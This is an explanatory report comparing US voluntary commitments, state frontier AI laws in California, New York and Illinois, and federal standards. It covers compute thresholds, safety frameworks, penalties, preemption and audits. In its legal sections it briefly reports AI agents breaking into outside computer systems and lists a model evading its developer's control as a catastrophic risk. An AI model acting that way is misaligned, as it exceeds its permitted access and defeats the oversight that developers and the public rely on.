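# How Voluntary Commitments, State Laws and Federal Standards for Frontier AI Converge on Shared Safety Rules

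## The three layers of rules for frontier AI

In the United States, three layers of rules govern the most capable AI models. Developers make public promises about how they will test and guard their models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some of those practices. The federal government sets standards or asks companies to follow them, but Congress has passed no statute for these models. All three layers address much the same risks, namely that a very capable model could help somebody make a weapon, attack computer systems unsupervised or escape its developer's control. They also include much the same measures, such as publishing a safety framework, which explains how a company handles severe risks, and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. They differ in whom they bind, how strict they are and who can act when a company falls short.

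### Frontier models and training compute

Frontier models are general-purpose systems of the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The state laws first define a broader term, "foundation model", as a model that a developer has trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and made adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model at the leading edge. Because "leading edge" is hard for a court to apply, the legislatures chose a numerical threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the California act, gives it as a model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) use the same figure.

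That number measures training compute, the total count of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that computers carry out while adjusting a model's internal parameters to fit its training data. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an otherwise careful comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, wrongly expands FLOPs as operations "per second", which would make the threshold a measure of hardware speed. The total includes later rounds of training, so if a developer fine-tunes an earlier foundation model or puts it through reinforcement learning, those operations are added to the ones from the original run.

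The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth of the threshold, and that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above the threshold in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). This estimate contradicts Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, which states that no current model meets the threshold and places it several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Epoch AI's figure is more reliable because it draws on training time, available hardware and xAI's own statements.

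The rules use training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, mostly because models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks and a developer can work out the figure before training starts. Outsiders have a harder time. Where a company does not disclose enough, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. In its own checks, those inferences missed by a factor of 2.2 on average, so nobody outside the company may know whether a borderline model exceeds the threshold.

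The 10^26 threshold also becomes outdated quickly. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed it by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. To keep up, California will have its Department of Technology reassess the definitions every year from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, 10^25, so it covers more models.

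### Why the rules single out a few companies

Because the compute threshold alone would treat a small laboratory with one very large training run the same as Google, the state laws add a revenue test. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. These companies have the main duties. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. They must publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

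California's legislature said in the act's findings that it wanted to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that smaller companies' models might later need a separate law. Brookings estimates that the act covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Brookings also relays the criticism that firms might stay just under the compute or revenue threshold to avoid the duties. This seems a limited worry for compute, since a company that held back its training would usually give up capability. The revenue threshold looks weaker, because a start-up with billions from investors but few customers could train a frontier model without having to publish a safety framework. The penalty clauses of all three statutes widen that gap because they apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller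 developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but is not subject to the civil penalties.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The framework duty concerns catastrophic risk, and the definition is narrower than the phrase suggests. It has two parts, and a risk must meet both. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. And in that incident the model must be doing one of the following:

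- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statutes require both the harm and one of the listed behaviours, but commentary often gets this wrong. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) both present them as alternatives, any one of which would be enough. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 200 people over a year, the deaths would fall outside the statutory definition, because there was no single incident and the model did none of the listed things. A cyberattack in which a human hacker directs every step with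 a model's help would probably fall outside it too.

The statutes expressly exclude risk from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, risk from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. They also do not count a fall in share prices as property damage.

### Who writes the rule, and what follows a breach

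A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required. Companies write it themselves or negotiate it with governments, and it binds only those who sign. CSIS counts twenty companies that signed the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A company that breaks its commitment may lose trust, customers or influence, but doing so does not in itself violate a frontier AI law.

The legislature writes the rules in a state statute, and a company that meets the statute's definition cannot opt out, even if it has no office in the state. New York's act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and Crowell & Moring conclude that the California, New York and Illinois laws in effect reach every major developer in the world. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation in California. New York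 and Illinois allow $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. These sums are small for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue, and the publicity of a lawsuit may well matter more.

Federal standards are harder to classify because a federal agency writes or requests them, but they are not necessarily binding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, evaluates models before release under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. Much of the federal layer therefore works like a voluntary commitment that a company makes to the government. The government can also impose binding restrictions. Also in June 2026, it used export controls to bar people who are not US citizens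 from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

The layers classify rules by where they come from, not by how specific they are. "Assess severe risks" is a principle that everyone can agree to but nobody can check. A standard would specify how to assess those risks, such as which tests to run, on which version of the model, and what result should stop a release. A legal duty makes somebody answerable to a public authority.

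The state laws impose legal duties but contain very little in the way of standards. A large frontier developer must write a document describing how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. It must then follow that document, but it chooses the thresholds itself. It must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, which leaves others to write the details.

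### How states can act first, and how federal law can displace them

American states can regulate without federal permission because they hold what courts call the police power, a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare that the federal government lacks. When Congress has not legislated on a subject, states can do so within constitutional limits.

When state and federal law conflict, federal law prevails under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. This displacement of state law is called preemption. *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), distinguishes express from implied preemption. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. It is implied when a court infers displacement from the structure and purpose of federal law, because federal rules cover the whole field, a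 company could not obey both sets of rules, or the state rule obstructs Congress's goals. Courts treat Congress's purpose as the main test. They sometimes also presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, though the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently (Adkins et al., 2023).

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. Baker Botts' *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape* points out that the order does not itself preempt or invalidate any of them. The order tells federal agencies to look for ways to do so, including lawsuits and conditions on funding.

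If Congress acts, much will depend on whether its rule is a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which does not. For example, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If Congress set a seven-day deadline as a floor, New York could keep its 72 hours, and a developer reporting in California would have to do so within seven days. If the seven-day deadline were a ceiling, New York's shorter deadline would no longer apply.

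The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants a strong federal floor that leaves states free to go further. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill of June 2026, would instead restrict for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Sacha Haworth, who directs the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, objects in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

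### Main events, 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order, since rescinded, that uses the 10^26 threshold.
- May 2024: leading AI companies sign the Seoul commitments.
- June 2024: the European Union enacts its AI Act.
- September 2024: Governor Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a much heavier frontier AI bill.
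- Mid-2025: Congress drops a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, the first state frontier AI law.
- December 2025: President Trump signs the order against state AI laws.
- 19 December 2025: Governor Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act.
- 1 January 2026: California's act takes effect.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs an amended RAISE Act that, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), closely tracks California's.
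- April 2026: Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos, a model that can find software vulnerabilities by the thousand.
- June 2026: the White House sets up its voluntary framework for early access to models.
- 6 July 2026: Governor Pritzker of Illinois signs the third state law.
- 29 September 2026: six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.
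- December 2026: Congress has still passed no frontier AI statute, and New York's act is weeks from taking effect.

### Same words, same practices, same level of safety

The rules can converge in wording while still requiring quite different things. All three state laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, and each requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess it. But only Illinois requires them to pay for an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

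Convergence could also mean that companies do the same things, and there is some evidence for this. Crowell & Moring advise developers to run a single compliance programme for all three states, and report that OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit all three on the day the Illinois House passed its bill. But this evidence covers only written policies. Researchers would need access to two developers' internal practices to find out whether they run comparable tests and take the results equally seriously.

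The strongest claim is that the rules are bringing companies to the same level of safety, so that a catastrophe is about as unlikely with one developer's model as with another's. Neither matching words nor matching practices would establish that. Two companies could each publish a framework, set a threshold for dangerous help with biological weapons and fully follow their own document, yet one could release a model that the other would have withheld, and both could still comply fully with current state laws.

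## How company promises become enforceable duties

Frontier developers were publishing safety frameworks before any law required them to. In the opening findings of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers credited the major developers with making frameworks an industry best practice, but complained that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough. The act made frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers. Tran (2025) observes in *Governing Frontier AI* that the act formalises what a few companies such as Anthropic already did and extends those practices to laboratories that had not adopted them. Each company still writes its own framework, though, so the state can enforce only what the company has included.

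### What the companies have promised

The Biden White House negotiated the earliest major set of promises. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the commitments under safety, security and public trust. For safety, companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack a model to find dangerous behaviour (known as red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. For security, they promised to guard the weights of unreleased models, which are the learned numbers needed to run a copy, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. For public trust, they promised to help people recognise AI-generated audio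 and images, publish their models' capabilities and limits, research risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, so they did not cover any product the companies were already selling. The companies also said they intended to follow the commitments only until regulations on the same issues came into force.

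The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in May 2024, are narrower and more demanding. Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, to explain how they would stay below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy the model if they could not. They also agreed to publish a safety framework covering all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By late 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve published frameworks. Twenty companies had signed, so several seem not to have kept even the promise to publish.

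Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Most such frameworks rest on "if-then" rules. For example, if tests show that a model can give a novice real help towards a biological weapon, the company must have particular defences against theft and misuse in place before release. In the strong version of these rules, a company that cannot put those defences in place stops development or deployment until it can.

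The newest text, the Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026, is much vaguer. King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions of international affairs, then led confidential talks on the wording. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) paraphrases all ten, including that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, that caution at the frontier is common sense, that humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and that the benefits and burdens of AI should be shared fairly. *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (ABC News, 2026) adds that developers are to address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks".

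Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), citing Politico, describes "practical implications" attached to each principle, some of them more concrete than the principles themselves. For example, anyone affected by a high-stakes decision involving AI, such as one in health care or the courts, should be able to appeal to a human.

It is unclear whether any company promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. However, Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names participants but no signatories, and states that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". Ditchley's account is safer to follow because Ditchley published the principles. OpenAI's George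 Osborne "welcomed" them, but that does not necessarily commit the company to do anything.

### How well companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues used public evidence to score all 16 signatories on the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers searched by hand and with an AI search tool, ignored leaks and press reports, and stopped at 31 December 2024.

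The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned full marks. Companies did worst by far on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, took the top six places, each with at least 60%.

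A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate published evidence, and the company may still have done the work. This matters most for weight security, because companies have good reason not to describe their defences in public. Some signatories also barely develop models of their own and have few weights to guard. The 17% score therefore probably makes the companies look worse than they were. A high score does not prove that the commitments worked, either, since OpenAI might have tested its models anyway. The more serious finding is that nobody outside the companies could tell, because the White House created no mechanism for monitoring the commitments or reporting progress to the public.

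In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI measured how much the safety frameworks commit companies to do. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

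| Area | Median | Best of all frameworks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and describing risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |

The low totals partly reflect the comparison with aviation, which has had decades of accidents to learn from. Stelling and colleagues accept that a young field may score badly against that standard. The specific gaps are harder to excuse. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably. Most hedged major decisions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, even though banks already employ them.

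The two sets of percentages are not comparable because Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of what companies did, while Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments without checking whether companies kept them. Both studies predate 1 January 2026, when California's act took effect, so neither can show how companies behave once they can be penalized for violating their frameworks.

### California's publish-and-follow rule

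SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. These include capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks from using its models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

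When the company deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. The report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments carried out under the framework, their results, how far outside evaluators took part and what else the company did to follow the framework. Outsiders can compare this report with the original promise, which they could not do under the White House commitments. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

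The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own frameworks. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. There is no such defence for failing to follow the framework.

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation applies to all of these duties, and the amount depends on how serious the breach is. Lawmakers first proposed a maximum of $10 million but cut it in late amendments that also added the good-faith defence, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the tech industry.

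### A worked example: the skipped test

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue writes this in its framework: "Before we release any new frontier model, independent biologists will spend ten working days testing whether it can help someone make a pathogen." Once the company publishes that sentence, the act requires it to run the test as described, even though nothing in the act required it to promise that particular test.

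In March a rival announces a launch, and the company releases its own model without calling in the biologists. It must then publish a transparency report. If it admits that no outsiders took part, anyone who compares the report with the framework can see the breach. If it leaves the subject out, the report is incomplete, which is itself a violation. The company instead writes that "external experts evaluated the model in line with our framework".

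An employee on the biological risk team knows this is untrue and tells the attorney general. The act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If the company sacks her and she shows that her disclosure contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have sacked her anyway. Speaking up would have been riskier for the biologists, because the late amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

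The attorney general investigates and finds no contract with any biologist and no test results. To win, he must show that the company is a large frontier developer, that its framework promised the test and that the test did not happen. He doesn't have to show that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed. The company might argue that the executive who signed the report honestly believed the test had taken place. That could defeat the claim about the false statement, but not the claim that the company broke its own framework.

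If the court counts the skipped test and the false statement as one violation each, the maximum penalty is $2 million, or 0.1% of the company's revenue. The act does not specify how to count violations, so a court might count more, for instance by treating each model version separately. The act's penalty clause provides only for money and does not let the attorney general order the company to run the test or withdraw the model, although he might seek such an order under other laws.

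If the framework had instead read "we may commission external testing where appropriate", the company could have skipped the biologists and disclosed this truthfully without breaking the act. This is why the hedged phrases that Stelling and colleagues found matter so much. They also point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

### Deception law

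A company's promise can have legal force without a frontier AI statute. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and every state has a similar consumer-protection law. Under the basic federal test, which is settled, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices or conduct. The company need not intend to deceive.

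The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long held companies to promises they made voluntarily. In 2014 it settled with Snapchat over claims that users' messages would disappear, when recipients had simple ways to keep them. No law had required Snapchat to offer disappearing messages, but once it advertised them it had to describe them truthfully. A first offence often leads to an order rather than a fine, but a company that breaks the order can face a large penalty. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over breaches of a 2012 privacy order.

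State penalties can also add up. California's unfair competition law allows public prosecutors to seek up to $2,500 per violation, far less than SB 53's $1 million, but courts can count many violations in a single marketing campaign. In 2022 a California appeal court approved about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on a very large number of separate misleading communications. A false safety claim that millions of people saw could therefore cost a company more under ordinary consumer law than under the frontier AI act.

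How far this reaches AI safety promises is debatable. "We take safety seriously" is almost certainly too vague to be deceptive, and most of the Dumfries House Principles would have the same problem, but a court can check a factual claim such as "Independent experts tested this model before release." It is harder to show that such a claim is material, because somebody who pays for a chatbot to help with spreadsheets may not care whether the developer tested it for help with pathogens, a danger that falls mostly on other people. Prosecutors could answer that customers, especially businesses, do care whether a product might cause a disaster, but they would need to persuade a court.

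California is now testing part of this in court. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents broke into outside computer systems. In the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) says the suit also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. The case is in San Francisco Superior Court, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal claim against conduct that unreasonably interferes with the community's rights, and it does not require a company to have promised anything.

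*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) records that Bonta had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September. The accusations are still unproved, but the suit shows that a state can use general law to challenge a developer's safety claims. The state may have needed to do so in this case because SB 53 did not cover the break-in, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

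### Negligence

Deception law concerns what a company said, while negligence law lets injured people sue for compensation when a company did not take reasonable care. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it fell short of the care a reasonable company would have taken, and that this failure caused their injury.

A safety promise could serve as evidence of whether a company took reasonable care. Courts often let a jury see a defendant's own safety rules, because these suggest which precautions the company thought sensible and feasible. But breaking an internal rule is not automatically negligence, since a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does.

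A frontier developer could not escape liability simply by showing that its rivals' safety frameworks were just as weak. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still found the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

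So far this is established law. Applying it to a frontier model raises several questions on which lawyers can reasonably disagree:

- Does a developer owe a duty of care to strangers whom a criminal injures with the help of its model?
- Does a breach of SB 53 count as presumptive evidence of negligence? California law allows that for some safety statutes, if the victim belongs to the group that the statute was meant to protect and suffers the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.
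- Does a public pledge to test models create a duty to carry out the tests carefully? Courts do sometimes hold people to protective tasks that they took on voluntarily, particularly when others relied on them.

SB 53 leaves all this to the courts. Its duties add to those in other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies.

Causation may be the biggest obstacle to a negligence claim. In the example of the skipped test, the victims of a later attack would have to show that the biologists would probably have found the danger, that the company would then have fixed the model or held it back, and that the attacker could not have done as well without the model. The attorney general does not have to prove any of this under SB 53. Negligence damages can be much larger because they have no million-dollar cap, but the claim arises only after people have been hurt and is far harder to prove.

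### A company can lawfully promise less

All these routes discourage strong, specific promises, because they penalize companies for falling short of what they promised. A developer that commits to ten days of testing by independent biologists takes on a legal risk that a vaguer rival avoids. Lawyers will therefore tend to advise vagueness, and SB 53 does little to stop them. For example, it requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" using third parties, and a paragraph explaining that the company seldom uses them would arguably be enough.

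Companies can also relax promises they have already made. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without clear justification. They also found that several companies measure their own risk against that of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking a commitment. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

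Under SB 53, a company can make such changes without any official's approval, but it must publish them with a justification within 30 days. The developer in the example might therefore have deleted its testing promise the day before the launch and explained the change a month later. It is uncertain whether a court would accept an unpublished revision as the framework in force at the launch.

Defenders of the act reply that disclosure is valuable even when the promises are weak, because it produces evidence for better rules later. In its findings, the legislature refers to building a "robust and transparent evidence environment". The argument has some force, because every commitment behind the combined score of 54% comes from a framework that a company has published. If lawmakers required one of those practices, the industry could not easily claim that it was impossible. The EU has already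 gone further than California by requiring signatories of its Code of Practice to give regulators frameworks that meet specified criteria.

However, much of the best evidence will not be public. Companies confidentially send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risk from internal use of their models. Lawmakers dropped a plan to make them publish the assessments. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the public will see only anonymised totals. The Department of Technology reviews the act's definitions each year, but it does not have to consider whether frameworks should contain more.

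Events in 2026 only partly support the reply. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to toughen a law it had once opposed. A break-in prompted the request, not a weakness that someone had found by reading the company's published framework.

### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic's handling of Mythos in April 2026 is probably the best case for voluntary restraint. Mythos's skill at finding software vulnerabilities would help defenders repair their systems but also help attackers break into them, so Anthropic restricted the model's release. No state law required this. SB 53 requires a developer to review its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but doesn't set a level of danger at which the developer must withhold it.

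The restriction also covered attacks that a criminal directs personally with a model's help, which the statutes' definition of catastrophic risk probably leaves out. Anthropic could act on its own judgment of the danger without waiting for lawmakers to amend the definition.

Anthropic's decision to restrict access to its model could bind only Anthropic. A competitor could release a model with the same abilities to everyone, provided that its own framework allowed this and it published the required report. Anthropic could also widen access whenever it liked, subject to the usual reporting duties, unless its framework required the restriction. In that case, lifting the restriction would violate SB 53 unless Anthropic revised the framework and published its reasons.

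Outsiders also had limited means of checking the decision. SB 53 treats giving a model to selected organisations for their own use as deployment, so even a narrow release requires a transparency report. If a developer kept such a model entirely in-house, it would have to send the state confidential summaries but would not have to publish a report. SB 53 does not let officials decide who should have access in either case. In June, however, the federal government used export controls to limit who could use Mythos, and Anthropic could not undo those limits by revising its own policy.

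## How one state's law became the model for others

California's first frontier AI bill went much further than making companies keep their published promises. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener wrote and the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Like the later laws, it required a written safety protocol. It also contained duties that no state has since enacted:

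- Before training a covered model, the developer had to be able to shut it down promptly, along with every copy under its control.
- The developer could not release the model, or use it for anything beyond training and testing, if this created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.
- Companies renting out large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and had to be able to cut that customer off.

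Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it selected models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, so it would cover a large model doing trivial work but could miss a small one making critical decisions. He thought this might give the public a false sense of security. Developers who publish their model weights objected for a different reason. Because anyone can alter a published model, they feared being held responsible for what strangers did with it.

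Newsom's objection is hard to reconcile with the law he signed a year later. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold, and its requirements depend no more on how people use a model than SB 1047's did. He seems to have minded the threshold much less once crossing it mainly meant that developers had to publish documents.

### What SB 53 left out

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and rewrote it that July, a month after the release of the final version of an expert report that Newsom had commissioned. The report emphasised transparency and incident reporting, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this may have encouraged Wiener to put its findings into his bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the law that resulted.

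SB 53 replaces the shutdown duty with a requirement that a developer explain how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, one of the ten topics in its safety framework. The developer may mention a shutdown procedure there, but it doesn't have to have one. In place of the release ban, SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it deploys a model. None of the three enacted laws includes the duties on computing providers.

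The case against the release ban was that nobody could say in advance what it prohibited. Courts routinely apply the "unreasonable risk" standard in negligence cases, but usually after an injury, when the facts are known. An AI developer would have had to apply it before release, to a model whose abilities nobody had fully measured. Supporters could answer that carmakers and engineers already work with this kind of uncertainty, and that without a ban a company can publish an alarming assessment of a model and release it the same day.

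Newsom gave no separate reason in his veto message for rejecting the shutdown and computing-provider duties. They were probably dropped because they belonged to a law that controlled what developers could do. If a state never orders anyone to stop, it has less need for companies to be able to shut down their models or for cloud providers to be able to cut off customers.

In his signing statement, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes, Newsom presented the lighter act as a blueprint for other states while the federal government lacked a comprehensive framework.

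### New York replaces its own law

New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, and its approach was closer to that of SB 1047. The act originally barred the deployment of models that posed unreasonable risks of death or injury, required broader incident reporting and set higher fines, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer's *New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the present figures. Earlier drafts had also included outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

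Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, a common arrangement in New York known as a chapter amendment. This one was unusually thorough, as the New York State Senate's text repeals the entire article Hochul had just signed and replaces it with a new one.

New York's lawmakers copied much of the new article from California's law, including the legislative findings, where they changed the name of the state. Both states' findings list "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits that AI might bring to their residents.

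Hochul publicly explained the change when she signed the bill, although Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote in February 2026 that she had not, and guessed that California's approach looked less vulnerable to an industry backlash. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, in which she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The replacement isn't very specific either, since each company still chooses its own tests and thresholds. But a company can tell more easily whether it has followed its own document than whether a court would call a risk unreasonable. This gives developers more certainty, which their lobbyists would have wanted, so Hochul's explanation and the political one are compatible.

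The rewrite has confused people about when the law takes effect. The original was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, about a week before Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, so the stricter version may technically have been in force briefly. The replacement moves the date to 1 January 2027. Under its last section, the act takes effect "immediately", but that does not apply to the sections containing the duties.

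### Illinois puts the audit back

Illinois lawmakers had several approaches to choose from in early 2026. A House bill, Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), would have created a law with the same title as California's and a public computing project called ILCompute to match California's CalCompute. Under a Senate bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not have been liable for critical harms from its model unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. California's SB 53, by contrast, leaves victims' existing rights unchanged.

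The bill that passed, SB 315, follows California's law and also leaves existing rights unchanged. MeriTalk reports votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate.

Its main addition is a mandatory annual audit by an outside firm. SB 1047 and early drafts of RAISE also required audits, as did a version of SB 53, according to a summary by LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service. The final texts of RAISE and SB 53 dropped the requirement, but SB 1047 still contained it when Newsom vetoed the bill. Michigan's bill, introduced in June 2025 and still not law, also called for audits.

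Under the Illinois act, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may insist on security measures, such as having the auditor read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

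Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. Independent verification would help in a case like the skipped biology test, which became known in California only because an employee spoke up. An auditor comparing the framework with the company's records would ask for the biologists' contract. Because the framework duties in the two states are nearly identical, California's attorney general could use the published Illinois report as a lead.

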